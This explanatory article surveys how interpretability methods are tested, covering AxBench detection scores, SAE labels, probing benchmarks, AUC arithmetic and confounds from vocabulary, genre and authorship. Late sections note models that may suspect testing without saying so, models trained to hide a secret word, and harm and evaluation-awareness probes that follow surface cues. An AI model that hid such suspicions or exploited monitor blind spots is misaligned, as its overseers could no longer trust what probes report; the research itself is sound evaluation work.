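# Testing interpretability methods: concept detection, steering, coverage, and the use of language models as graders

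## What do interpretability methods claim, and how can the claims be tested?

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a trained neural network between its input and its output. For language models, most of this work examines the numbers a model computes as it reads or writes text. An interpretability method matches some of those numbers to a concept, meaning a property of text that a person can name, such as sarcasm or a mention of the Golden Gate Bridge. These matches can be wrong, so researchers build benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, to measure how often that happens and to compare methods. The usual tasks are detecting a named concept from the numbers alone, steering the model towards writing about it, and listing the concepts present without being told what to look for.

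### Activations, layers and directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. The vector the model computes for a token at a given layer is the token's activation at that layer. GPT-2 small, an old model still used in experiments, has 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers, so a sentence of ten tokens produces 120 activations.

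Each layer adds something to the vector it receives, so a single running sum leads from the first layer to the last. Researchers call this sum the residual stream, and the methods described below mostly take their activations from it. Information also moves only forward through the text. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) illustrate this in *Steering LLMs?* with the sentences "The bar closes at 4" and "The bar is made of metal". The activation on "bar" is the same in both, because the words that settle its meaning come later. A concept can therefore be detectable at some tokens of a text and not at others, so a benchmark that labels whole texts must combine many token scores into one.

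Why expect a concept to show up in these vectors in any simple form? The working assumption of most of the field is the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that concepts correspond to directions in the space of activations. It owes much to an old observation about word vectors: subtracting "queen" from "king" gives roughly the same vector as subtracting "woman" from "man", as if one fixed step led from male to female. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) puts the hypothesis in its barest form. An activation $h$ is a sum of concept vectors, $h = c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_n$. To read off one concept, choose a direction $w$ and take the dot product, that is, multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up:

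$$h \cdot w = c_1 \cdot w + c_2 \cdot w + \dots + c_n \cdot w$$

If every other concept's vector is at right angles to $w$, only the target concept contributes to the reading. In practice, models seem to represent far more concepts than a vector has entries, which is called superposition. The concept vectors then cannot all be at right angles to one another, so every reading includes small contributions from other concepts.

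Researchers dispute how far the linear representation hypothesis holds. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong version, on which all features are linear directions, from a weak one, on which some are. The strong version has counterexamples, such as models that arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak version is so loose that hardly anything could refute it. Lee and colleagues conclude that such a claim is well defined only if it specifies the model, the layer, the dataset and the exact definition of the concept. The definition alone can determine whether the claim holds. They cite work on a model trained on records of Othello games. Linear classifiers reading its activations were only 62–75% accurate at telling whether a square held a black or a white stone, but 99% accurate at telling whether the stone belonged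 to the player about to move or to the opponent.

### Finding one concept in five ways

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) introduced the AxBench benchmark, whose main set holds 500 concepts. One is "references to JSON objects and their properties in programming contexts". JSON is a plain-text format that stores data as name-value pairs inside curly braces. For each concept, the benchmark supplies positive texts, which express it, and negative texts, which do not. Some of the negatives are hard negatives, which resemble the positives in topic or wording but lack the concept. *Retrieval is Enough* (Balasubramanian and Feizi, 2026) gives code that manipulates data structures without referring to JSON as an example of a hard negative for the JSON concept.

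The simplest method, difference-in-means, needs only two sets of labelled text, such as JSON texts and other texts. It averages the activations over all tokens in each set, then subtracts the average for the other texts from the average for the JSON texts. The result is a direction, and its dot product with a new activation is a detection score. Adding a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model writes is a form of steering, and the size of the multiple is the steering strength.

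A linear probe also finds a direction from the same two piles, but does so by training a classifier to predict the label. In AxBench, each token inherits the label of its text, so the word "the" in a passage about JSON counts as a positive example. The probe's direction can differ a good deal from the difference-in-means direction, because training favours whatever separates the piles best, while difference-in-means includes every average difference between them, whether or not it helps to separate them.

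Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are trained without labels. An SAE is a small network with an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns an activation $x$ into a long list of feature values, $z = \sigma(xW_{enc} + b_{enc})$, where $\sigma$ sets values below a threshold to zero. The decoder approximates the activation as a weighted sum, $\hat{x} = zW_{dec} + b_{dec}$. Training penalises both the reconstruction error and the number of features in use, so that each activation becomes a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. One of the SAEs in Gemma Scope, a public collection for Google's Gemma 2 models, has about 131,000 features. Each feature has an encoder vector and a decoder vector. AxBench uses the encoder vector for detection and the decoder vector for steering, so its two tests of the same feature evaluate different vectors.

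Training an SAE produces features without explanations of what they represent. Jørgensen and Hansen describe an SAE as a set of linear probes whose labels are unknown. Usually, a language model then reads texts on which a feature is active and writes a short explanation, also called a label. The JSON phrase is one such explanation, written for a feature at layer 31 of Gemma-2-9B. Jørgensen and Hansen instead match features to the tags that Stack Exchange users gave their own posts.

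An activation oracle answers questions in words. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, fine-tune a copy of the model under study so that it accepts activations as part of its prompt. The prompt contains placeholder tokens, and after the second layer the method adds the activation $v$ to the vector $h$ already at that position, rescaled to match its length:

$$h' = h + \|h\|\,\frac{v}{\|v\|}$$

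The oracle is trained on about a million examples, which consist of questions about a chat assistant's standing instructions, yes-or-no questions about a text, and exercises in guessing the words just before or after the activation. To test for JSON, Balasubramanian and Feizi ask the oracle whether the text involves JSON and use the log-probability of "Yes" minus that of "No" as the score. An oracle does not produce a direction that could be used for steering.

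Balasubramanian and Feizi's own method, HARP, requires no training. It stores some 26 million activations from about 3,900 documents in a database, each with the text around it. An agent, here a language model that calls tools in a loop, receives an unknown activation $a$ without the text it came from. It fetches the most similar stored activations, reads their snippets and guesses a common theme. It then averages suitable examples into a direction $u$ of length one, subtracts the activation's component along $u$ to get $a - (a \cdot u)u$, and searches again with the remainder. For detection, where the concept is known in advance (JSON, for example), HARP is difference-in-means on examples the agent writes, which are 25 pairs of sentences that differ only in the concept.

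### Four claims that sound alike

Suppose a paper reports a "JSON direction" at layer 31. On the weakest interpretation, this means that the activation contains information about JSON. Concept detection tests this claim by scoring new texts along the direction and checking whether those with JSON score higher than those without. The result is usually summarized as the ROC AUC, the probability that a random text with JSON scores higher than a random one without. Success shows that the information, or something that occurs with it, such as curly braces, can be recovered from outside the model. Failure is harder to interpret. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes what an activation contains from what an oracle can express in words, and an oracle that answers "No" when asked about JSON may have failed to express information that is in the activation.

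A stronger claim is that the direction can change what the model does. Steering tests this by adding the direction to the model's activations while it answers an unrelated question, such as one about natural selection, and checking whether JSON appears in the answer. Unlike detection, this tests for a causal effect. But it shows only how the model responds to an added vector, which is often far larger than would occur in normal use.

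Park and colleagues showed that, with a suitable choice of inner product, measuring a concept with a linear probe and changing it by adding a vector fit into a single geometric account. Lee and colleagues discuss this theoretical result, which covers only the last layer, just before the model picks its next token. AxBench works on intermediate layers, where the result doesn't guarantee that one test can replace the other, so it has to test detection and steering separately.

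A feature may be real but have the wrong explanation. For example, it might respond to any opening brace, including those in C or CSS, but be labeled as a JSON feature. Researchers check explanations with explanation scoring, in which a language model reads the explanation and predicts where the feature is active. These predictions are scored against the feature's own activation values, whereas concept detection is scored against the labels on the texts. When a method produces a list of concepts for an activation, the list may also be incomplete. Coverage measures this as the share of the concepts in a text or on a reference list that the method's list captures.

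The most ambitious claim is that the model uses the representation. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, distinguishes features that a network uses from features that it "represents but does not read". For example, a model could carry a clear trace of JSON at layer 31 that no later layer uses. Testing for use requires intervening while the model does an ordinary task. Researchers can delete the feature while the model completes a JSON file and check whether the file still comes out right. In activation patching, they run the model on two prompts that differ in one respect, copy an activation from one run into the other, and check whether the output changes accordingly. Deletion tests whether the representation is necessary, while steering can at most test whether it is sufficient. Neither result implies the other, since a model may hold the same information in several places.

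### Why there is no answer key

Interpretability methods are harder to test than a spam filter, because a person can read a message and say whether it is spam, but nobody can read an activation and say what it represents. The model's representations come from training rather than from a programmer, so they have no documentation. Wu and colleagues call the evaluation of SAEs an open problem because there is "no ground-truth set of features to compare against".

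A person can read the text and say whether it mentions JSON, and benchmarks rely heavily on this as a substitute for knowing whether the model represents JSON. But the model may not represent JSON at layer 31 even if the passage mentions it, and it may represent JSON when the passage contains none, for example because it is about to write some. It is also unclear whether some text counts as a mention of JSON, such as a printed Python dictionary, which looks almost the same as a JSON object.

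The gap matters most where people most want to use these tools. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cites the system cards, the documents that accompany a model's release, for Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos 5. In these, interpretability tools are used to address questions such as whether the model suspects it is being tested but doesn't write this. No independent method can settle that question, so the paper turns to a proxy, a question of the same kind whose answer is known. Karvonen and colleagues use such proxies when they study models that other researchers fine-tuned to hint at a secret word without stating it. Because the word is known, anyone can check the oracle's guess. A proxy is useful only to the extent that it resembles the real case, and a secret taught by fine-tuning may be represented in the activations quite differently from a suspicion that arose in ordinary training.

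Language models can cheaply generate labeled examples for hundreds of concepts at once. Wu and colleagues create positive examples by having GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, answer ordinary instructions while working in the concept. The random negatives are the Gemma model's own answers to instructions with no concept attached. For the hard negatives, GPT-4o mini writes text that uses a word related to the concept in a different sense. Each example costs less than $0.00006. These synthetic labels reflect what the model writing the text was supposed to do, so they are correct only to the extent that it complied.

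Steering is even harder to check because its output is free text, and no fixed string counts as correct. Someone has to judge whether each answer brings in the concept (JSON, for example), still addresses the question and reads as fluent English. AxBench tries 14 steering strengths on 10 instructions for each of 500 concepts, which makes 70,000 answers for one method at one layer, and each needs three ratings. People could rate a sample, but to rate the full set, Wu and colleagues use an LM grader, a language model prompted with scoring instructions. Comparing lists of concepts poses a similar problem, because "fisheries" and "fishing rights" may or may not count as a match, and a language model usually makes that judgment too.

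Language models have several roles in the JSON example. One wrote the phrase that defines the concept; Wu and colleagues report that most of the labels on their list came from GPT-3.5 Turbo or GPT-4o mini. GPT-4o mini also wrote the texts that count as expressing the concept and grades the steered answers. If these models share a loose notion of what counts as a reference to JSON, the definition, the examples and the grades will all reflect it, and comparing them with one another will not reveal the problem.

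## How is concept detection scored?

In concept detection, each text has a yes-or-no label for whether it contains the concept, and each method gives the text a number. The score measures how often texts with the concept get higher numbers than texts without it, so this step doesn't need an LM grader. The result depends on earlier choices about how the benchmark obtains its texts and how a method turns hundreds of token scores into one score per text.

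### The texts in AxBench

AxBench takes its concepts from Neuronpedia, a website that publishes SAE features with their labels. Wu and colleagues sampled 500 feature labels from the Gemma Scope SAEs and tested detection at layers 10 and 20 of Gemma-2-2B and layers 20 and 31 of Gemma-2-9B. Each concept has 144 texts for training and about 72 for testing. Drawing concepts from SAE labels should favour SAEs, since each concept comes with a feature that supposedly represents it.

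About half of the test texts are positives written by GPT-4o mini, and the ordinary negatives come from Gemma itself. GPT-4o mini also writes the hard negatives. It lists words related to the concept, keeps those with more than one meaning, and picks a meaning unrelated to the concept. For JSON, the list might include "key", which can also mean a musical key. GPT-4o mini would then write a passage about a sonata in the key of D minor, and a method that reacts to the word alone would wrongly score it as JSON. Some concepts yield fewer usable words than others, so the size of the test set varies a little.

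The positive examples and the ordinary negative examples have different authors, so a method could classify some of them correctly by detecting writing style rather than the concept.

### Counting pairs

To compute a ROC AUC, take every possible pair of one positive and one negative text. A pair counts 1 if the positive has the higher score, ½ if the two are equal and 0 otherwise, and the AUC is the average over all pairs. With scores $s_i$ for the $n_+$ positives and $t_j$ for the $n_-$ negatives:

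$$\mathrm{AUC} = \frac{1}{n_+ n_-}\sum_{i,j}\left(\mathbf{1}[s_i > t_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[s_i = t_j]\right)$$

Suppose three JSON texts score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three non-JSON texts score 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Pairing each JSON text with each non-JSON text gives nine pairs. The JSON text scores higher in all nine, so the AUC is 1.0. If the highest non-JSON score were 0.5 instead of 0.3, it would be higher than the JSON score of 0.4, and the AUC would drop to 8/9, or about 0.89. If it were exactly 0.4, that pair would count as half, and the AUC would be 8.5/9, or about 0.94.

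AUC depends only on the order of the scores. In the first version of the example, a cutoff of 0.5 would miss the third JSON text, but the AUC is still perfect because another cutoff, such as 0.35, separates the two groups completely. This makes AUC convenient for comparing methods whose scores have different units, such as a dot product and a log-probability. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

An AxBench test set with 36 positives and 36 negatives contains 1,296 positive-negative pairs, so an AUC of 0.942 means that roughly 75 pairs are in the wrong order. AxBench computes one AUC per concept and reports the mean over the 500 concepts, which could hide a good deal of variation between easy and hard concepts.

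### One score per text

Pooling combines a text's token scores into one score, and two common methods, taking the maximum and taking the mean, can rank texts differently. Suppose an essay on web design mentions JSON once and has token scores of 0, 0, 6, 0 and 0, while a Python tutorial looks faintly like JSON throughout and scores 2 on each of its five tokens. The maximum ranks the essay first (6 against 2), while the mean ranks the tutorial first (2 against 1.2).

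It isn't clear whether Wu and colleagues used the maximum or the mean of a text's token scores to produce the AxBench results. They refer to the maximum when they explain how they choose SAE features from training data, but their results section describes the text's score as the mean. The README for their code explains how to run the detection test without specifying either.

The ambiguity could matter more for some methods than for others. According to *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (2025), the reliable evidence for a concept is concentrated in a few tokens with very high scores, which would favour the maximum or something close to it. For SAE features, however, detection was about equally good whatever fraction of the top tokens counted. The paper suggests that the penalty on active features during SAE training may shrink the gap between the strongest and middling responses. If that is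 right, switching from the mean to the maximum would help difference-in-means more than it would help an SAE.

Balasubramanian and Feizi test ten AxBench concepts at layer 31 of Gemma-2-9B and use the maximum for their method, HARP. But they give the activation oracle a single activation averaged over the whole answer, so a difference between the two methods may partly come from pooling. One clear advantage of their scoring is a second AUC that includes only the hard negatives. A mean over all negatives can look excellent when a method separates the concept from every unrelated text but does poorly on texts that resemble it.

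*PoolBench* (2026) is a benchmark for comparing pooling rules. It keeps the layout of the texts nearly constant, with 300 to 500 tokens for most concepts, so that a rule such as "use the last token" is tested under similar conditions each time. It trains a logistic regression classifier on 700 texts per class for each rule and treats 0.05 as the smallest difference in AUC that its design can detect. By that standard, many of the gaps on a single concept in a benchmark the size of AxBench would be too small to interpret, although averaging over 500 concepts makes the mean far more precise.

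### What the methods scored

The table gives each method's average over the four layers, followed by its mean AUC at each layer.

| Method | Average | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.948 | 0.946 | 0.955 | 0.921 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.940 | 0.946 | 0.933 | 0.942 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.952 | 0.965 | 0.966 | 0.869 |
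| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.910 | 0.921 | 0.940 | 0.943 |
| SAE, feature chosen on training data | 0.917 | 0.924 | 0.911 | 0.924 | 0.907 |
| Bag of words | 0.914 | 0.909 | 0.931 | 0.904 | 0.912 |
| SAE, feature chosen by label | 0.695 | 0.735 | 0.755 | 0.631 | 0.659 |

ReFT-r1, short for rank-1 representation finetuning, is Wu and colleagues' own method. It trains one direction both to detect a concept and to steer towards it. It comes first in three columns but drops to 0.869 at layer 31 of the larger model, below every other method in the table except the SAE feature chosen by label. On average, Wu and colleagues find no statistically significant difference between ReFT-r1, the linear probe and difference-in-means, even though the first two need training and difference-in-means takes only one subtraction to compute.

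Prompting and bag of words do not use activations. For prompting, a language model reads the text and rates the presence of the concept as 0, 1 or 2. Having only three possible ratings creates many ties, each of which counts half, so a finer scale might raise the score of 0.929. Bag of words is a logistic regression on word counts, and its score of 0.914 suggests that much of the test can be solved from vocabulary.

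Two methods do worse than guessing. Both train a classifier and then trace its decision back to individual tokens. One of them, which multiplies the input by the gradient, has an average AUC of 0.246, so it usually ranks negatives above positives. Reversing the sign of its scores would raise the average to 0.754, which is better than the SAE feature chosen by label. So an AUC far below 0.5, unlike one of 0.5, suggests that a method's scores contain information about the concept but have the wrong sign.

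Wu and colleagues also ran a test in which the concept is rare, as it would be in ordinary text. They added 3,600 negatives per concept, so only about 1% of the texts were positive. AUC is a poor measure of how much this hurts a method, because adding negatives of the same kind doesn't change the share of correctly ordered pairs. They used the F1 score instead, which combines precision (the share of flagged texts that are positive) with recall (the share of positives that the method flags). At layer 10 of Gemma-2-2B, difference-in-means fell from an F1 of 0.918 on balanced data to 0.711, and the SAE feature chosen by label fell from 0.765 to 0.281. For comparison, flagging every text in a balanced set gives an F1 of 0.667. The ranking of the methods stayed much the same.

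### The same SAE, with and without its labels

The two SAE rows in the table use the same SAEs and test texts, and differ only in how Wu and colleagues picked the feature for each concept. For the lower row, they used the feature whose label supplied the concept. For JSON, this was the feature that Neuronpedia lists under the JSON phrase. For the upper row, which they call SAE-A, they ignored the labels, computed every feature's AUC on the 144 training texts and picked the feature with the highest AUC.

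The average rises from 0.695 to 0.917. Evidently the SAE usually contains a feature that separates the positive texts from the negative ones, but choosing by label often picks a different one. Flaws that affect all the SAE's features can't explain the gap, because SAE-A shares them. One such flaw is that the SAEs for Gemma-2-2B were trained on the base model, while AxBench uses the instruction-tuned version.

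Some labels may be too broad rather than simply false, because a feature may respond to only part of what its label describes. Suppose the JSON feature is active on 40% of the JSON texts and on none of the others. When it is active, the JSON text scores higher than the text it is paired with. When it isn't, both texts score zero and the pair counts as half. The AUC is then 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.70, close to the average in the table, even with no false positives. Wu and colleagues attribute some of the poor result to the automatic labelling, which they describe as skewed towards individual tokens and likely to miss more abstract concepts.

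SAE-A has its own advantage because it uses labelled examples to search thousands of features. Its score of 0.917 comes from separate test texts, so a lucky match on the training texts would not help it much. But the search picks whatever feature separates the two groups, and that feature may not represent the concept.

The headline comparison of 0.942 with 0.695 is therefore between difference-in-means, which learns from 144 labelled texts, and an SAE feature chosen by label, which uses only the concept's name. SAE-A learns from the same texts as difference-in-means and scores only 0.025 lower. The SAE feature chosen by label is better compared with prompting, which also starts from the concept's name and scores 0.929, or 0.234 higher.

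*Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies the same selection rule to regions of activation space instead of SAE features, keeping the region with the highest AUC on the 144 training texts for each concept. On all 500 concepts at layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, it reaches an AUC of 0.937, compared with 0.911 for SAE-A and 0.946 for difference-in-means. It uses about a thousandth of the tokens that went into building the SAE. The scores for the older methods are taken from Wu and colleagues, so the comparison does not check the original results.

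### Probing on real datasets

Testing a single feature may be a harsh test of an SAE, since a concept could be spread over several. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested several features together. They collected 113 datasets with yes-or-no labels instead of having a language model write the texts. The tasks include deciding whether a headline ran on the front page, whether one sentence logically follows from another, and whether a named athlete plays basketball. They ran most of the experiments on layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B and repeated the core ones on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B.

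They use only the activation on the last token of each text, which avoids the pooling problem. Unlike AxBench, this test requires the model to have carried the information forward to the end of the text. A concept that is plain on one token in the middle may be only weakly represented in the last token's activation.

To build an SAE probe, Kantamneni and colleagues run the activations through the SAE's encoder and compute each feature's average value separately for the positive and negative training texts. They keep the $k$ features with the largest gap between the two averages, which is difference-in-means applied to feature values, and train a logistic regression on those features alone. They use $k = 16$ for probes that a person can inspect and $k = 128$ for accuracy. They compare SAE probes with five methods that work directly on the activations: logistic regression, logistic regression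 on compressed activations, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network.

With so many SAEs and settings to choose from, some SAE probe will score best on any given dataset by chance. Kantamneni and colleagues guard against this with a procedure they call the "quiver of arrows". For each dataset, they pick the method with the best AUC on validation data and record its performance on separate test data. They do this twice, once with SAE probes among the candidates and once without. The difference in test performance measures what a researcher would gain from having SAE probes available.

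With up to 1,024 balanced training examples, the procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average test performance fell slightly. A large, clean training set leaves little for an SAE to add, so Kantamneni and colleagues also tried cutting the training set to as few as two examples, making one class as rare as 5%, and flipping up to half of the training labels. SAE probes did not improve average performance in any of these conditions, although in some the procedure chose them for as many as 40 datasets. On eight tasks where the test texts differed from the training data, for example by being in another language, ordinary logistic regression generalised better than the SAE probe.

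One of those tasks was recognising mentions of a living room. Of the eight features in the SAE probe, one had a label about living rooms and another about materials in scientific experiments. Kantamneni and colleagues asked o1, an OpenAI model, to rank the features by how relevant their labels were. Keeping only the top-ranked feature raised the AUC on the shifted texts by 0.024. So labels can help to remove a feature that reflects a coincidence in the training data, even if they are unreliable as the sole guide to a concept.

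The overall result makes sense because an SAE computes its features from the activation, so they cannot contain information that the activation lacks. *Position* (2025), which argues for using SAEs to discover unknown concepts, points out that the SAE's reconstruction contains strictly less information. An SAE probe can outperform a probe on the activation only if the features make the information easier to learn from. Kantamneni and colleagues expected this to happen when data was scarce, so the negative result in that setting is stronger evidence against SAE probes than the one under standard conditions.

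Their conclusion also depends on using strong baselines, since a badly trained probe would have made SAEs look better. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) gives an idea of the size of this effect. On a varied set of classification tasks, logistic regression from earlier work had a median AUC of 0.944, while the paper's own linear probe had 0.814. The authors attribute the difference to their training settings, which they had tuned for much larger probes. This gap of 0.13 between two linear classifiers is several times the gap between difference-in-means and SAE-A in AxBench.

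### Sparse probing as a score for SAEs

Kantamneni and colleagues compare SAEs with other methods, while *SAEBench* (2025), a suite of tests for SAEs, uses similar tasks to compare SAEs with each other. Its sparse-probing test trains a classifier on a few features to predict attributes such as a person's profession or the language of a text. High accuracy with very few features suggests that the SAE represents the concept in those features rather than spreading it across many. The original test has five datasets, and a later addition, sae-probes, uses the 113 datasets from Kantamneni and colleagues.

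Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran both tests five times on one Gemma Scope SAE at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, changing only the random seed. The last column shows the smallest score difference between two SAEs, each run once, that is unlikely to be noise.

| Test | Features used | Mean accuracy | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 5 datasets | 1 | 0.722 | 0.035 |
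| Sparse probing, 5 datasets | 5 | 0.852 | 0.012 |
| sae-probes, 113 datasets | 1 | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| sae-probes, 113 datasets | 5 | 0.800 | 0.008 |

These figures are accuracies, the share of texts that the classifier gets right, so they cannot be compared with the AUCs in AxBench. Accuracy rises when the classifier uses five features instead of one, which supports the suspicion that a single feature often captures only part of a concept.

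Researchers usually compare variants of one SAE design, so the differences between them are often small. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE, a type that learns several nested dictionaries at once, with three random seeds each. On sparse probing with a single feature, a different variant scored best for each seed. Variants that ranked higher with one feature tended to rank lower with ten, with a correlation of −0.4 between the rankings. The larger sae-probes set was the most reliable of the SAE quality tests that Chanin examined, though it also separated the variants poorly.

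Some of the 113 datasets test closely related concepts, so their results are not independent. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) therefore sorts the tasks into 60 families and averages within each family before comparing SAEs. It estimates uncertainty by resampling whole families 10,000 times. The paper proposes a new way to train SAEs, but on a pair of SAEs for the small model Pythia-160M, the new method brought no gain on these tasks with one, two or five features.

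## When does a high detection score mislead?

An AUC measures how well a method separates a concept's positive examples from one particular set of negatives. If those negatives are easy, or differ from the positives in ways unrelated to the concept, a method can score well while hardly detecting the concept.

### Easy negatives hide failures on hard ones

In the earlier example, three JSON texts score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and three unrelated texts score 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, so the AUC is 1.0. Suppose we add two hard negatives full of curly braces, a CSS stylesheet that scores 0.8 and a C function that scores 0.5. The JSON text at 0.9 outscores both, the one at 0.7 outscores only the C function, and the one at 0.4 outscores neither. Three of these six pairs are in the right order, so the AUC on the hard negatives is 0.5, no better than guessing. Over all five negatives, 12 of 15 pairs are in the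 right order, so the AUC is 0.8, which looks good.

The three numbers obey a simple rule. Each pair contains exactly one negative, so the pairs divide into those with a random negative and those with a hard one. With $n_+$ positives, $n_r$ random negatives and $n_h$ hard negatives, the first group has $n_+ n_r$ pairs and the second has $n_+ n_h$. The number of correctly ordered pairs is each group's size times its own AUC. Dividing by the total number of pairs cancels $n_+$:

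$$\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{all}} = \frac{n_r\,\mathrm{AUC}_r + n_h\,\mathrm{AUC}_h}{n_r + n_h}$$

The full AUC is therefore the average of the other two, weighted by the number of negatives of each kind. In the example it is (3 × 1.0 + 2 × 0.5) / 5 = 0.8.

AxBench has few hard negatives, so they have little effect on the detection score. Its test sets average about 76 texts per concept. If 36 are positives and 36 are random negatives, about four are hard negatives, or 10% of all negatives. A method that separated the positives from the random negatives perfectly and guessed on the hard ones would score 0.95, which is higher than any method's average in AxBench. Even a method that ranked every hard negative above every positive would score 0.90.

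### HARP and the activation oracle on hard negatives

Balasubramanian and Feizi report a separate AUC for hard negatives. Each of their ten AxBench concepts has 36 positives, 36 random negatives and two to eight hard negatives. The total is 768 texts, so 48 are hard negatives. These make up about 12% of all negatives, so they have about 12% of the weight in the full AUC.

| Method | All negatives | Hard negatives only | Random negatives only (calculated) |
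|---|---|---|---|
| HARP | 0.892 | 0.856 | about 0.90 |
| Activation oracle | 0.877 | 0.756 | about 0.89 |
| SAE, feature chosen by label | 0.704 | 0.693 | about 0.71 |

The last column, which is not in the paper, comes from solving the rule above for the AUC on random negatives. It is approximate because it uses 4.8 hard negatives per concept, and the actual number varies. HARP and the oracle are practically level on random negatives. HARP leads by 0.10 on hard negatives, but by only 0.015 in the full AUC.

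Balasubramanian and Feizi take the drop in the oracle's score as a sign that it relies partly on surface cues. The SAE feature's score hardly drops, but this doesn't show that the feature is robust, because its score on random negatives is already low. If a feature stays at zero on many of the positives, those positives will tie with both hard and random negatives.

HARP's better result may come from how it builds its direction. For the concept of gender, its agent might pair "The doctor said she would call back" with the same sentence containing "he". Whatever the paired sentences share, including their topic, largely cancels when HARP subtracts the average for one set from the average for the other. But the agent runs on GPT-4o mini, which also wrote AxBench's positives and hard negatives. HARP's examples and the test texts may therefore reflect the same idea of what the concept covers,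 which would give HARP an advantage the oracle didn't have.

An AUC based on only two to eight hard negatives is imprecise. Each hard negative contributes the share of positives that outscore it, and the AUC on hard negatives is the average of these shares. With two hard negatives, a single odd passage therefore determines half of the score. If the shares have a standard deviation of 0.25, which is plausible for AUCs in this range, the standard error for one concept is about 0.18 with two hard negatives and 0.09 with eight.

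On the same assumption, averaging over ten concepts reduces the standard error of each method's mean to about 0.04. The standard error of the difference between two methods is then about 0.05, or less if both do badly on the same passages. The lead of 0.10 is about two standard errors, so it is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. Balasubramanian and Feizi give no error bars because, they say, these would be much smaller than the effects. That is hard to accept for the hard-negative scores, especially since results on ten concepts are weak evidence of how the methods would do on others.

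### Vocabulary, genre and authorship

A method can also score well by detecting something that merely accompanies the concept in the test data. In AxBench, bag of words scores within 0.028 of difference-in-means on average. Wu and colleagues write that bag of words exploits "statistical biases inherent in LLM-generated data".

For some concepts, the words in a text are good evidence. One concept in AxBench is "references to rental services and associated equipment", and a text that mentions renting a drill does refer to a rental service. If a method that uses only words scores close to difference-in-means, that doesn't prove difference-in-means relies on vocabulary, since two methods can reach the same answers in different ways. But it does make a high score weak evidence that a method has found anything inside the model.

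The way Wu and colleagues choose instructions can let a detector score well by recognising an example's genre rather than its concept. They label each concept as text, code or mathematics and draw the instructions for its positives from that genre. For the random negatives, 70% of the instructions come from text, 15% from code and 15% from mathematics. JSON is a code concept, so all its positives answer coding instructions, while only 15% of its random negatives do. A detector that recognised only code would score 85% of the random negatives below the positives and give the other 15% the same score as the positives. Its AUC on random negatives would be 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.5 = 0.925. The same calculation applies to mathematics, and together the two genres cover more than a third of the concepts at layer 31 of Gemma-2-9B.

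Another cue is which model wrote the text, and the models' different prompts strengthen it. GPT-4o mini wrote the positives and was instructed to use plain text without extra formatting and to include the concept even if the result was not fully coherent. The negatives are Gemma's ordinary answers, which often contain bullet points and bold headings. The number of asterisks might therefore separate the two groups rather well, as might a slight oddness in the prose.

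These cues favour methods that learn from AxBench's training texts, such as difference-in-means, linear probes and bag of words. Prompting, the activation oracle and an SAE feature chosen by label don't use those texts, so they can't learn that positives lack bullet points. HARP can't learn this either, because its agent writes both sides of each pair. Hard negatives remove much of the authorship cue, since GPT-4o mini writes them too, but as shown above they count for only about a tenth of the score.

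One easy check would be to use the direction trained for JSON to score positives for an unrelated code concept against the random negatives. If the direction responds only to JSON, it shouldn't separate the two groups. How far the AUC exceeds 0.5 would show how much of the original score came from authorship, formatting and genre.

### Probes that follow surface cues

This problem also occurs outside AxBench's synthetic texts. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to flag harmful requests from the last token's activation in seven models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. The probes were more than 98% accurate on unseen texts from the same datasets. A naive Bayes classifier that used only counts of words and short word sequences was between 84% and 100% accurate.

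They then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of the requests with something harmless while keeping the sentence structure. The probes still flagged most of these requests as harmful, so their accuracy fell to between 8% and 37%. When GPT-4o paraphrased the harmless versions to change their structure too, accuracy rose to 83% or more. The probes had evidently learned the sentence structure typical of requests in the harmful datasets. The probes also wrongly flagged 40–80% of harmless questions containing alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process.

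The activations may still contain information about harm despite these results. The training data contained few harmless requests with the same structure as the harmful ones, so a probe could do well in training by detecting that structure alone. Accuracy, unlike AUC, also depends on a cutoff, and the probes may have scored the harmful originals higher than the harmless rewrites while putting both above it. The results are strong evidence against a filter that has to use that cutoff, but weaker evidence against the claim that a direction carries some information about harm.

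Research on evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, faces the same problem. Researchers usually train probes for it to distinguish benchmark questions from ordinary chats, which also differ in format. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) puts prompts of one kind into the format of the other and finds that the probes' outputs depend largely on format. Such a probe might falsely detect evaluation awareness whenever a real user asks a multiple-choice question.

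The training data can be improved by designing it in pairs so that format no longer predicts context. According to *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), Devbunova found that a genuine signal emerges from such data. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) builds its direction from 16 pairs of prompts matched in style, length and topic. Both prompts in a pair set the same task, but one presents it as a user's request and the other as part of an evaluation. Some of the evaluation prompts mention a benchmark or test, so the direction could still partly represent those words.

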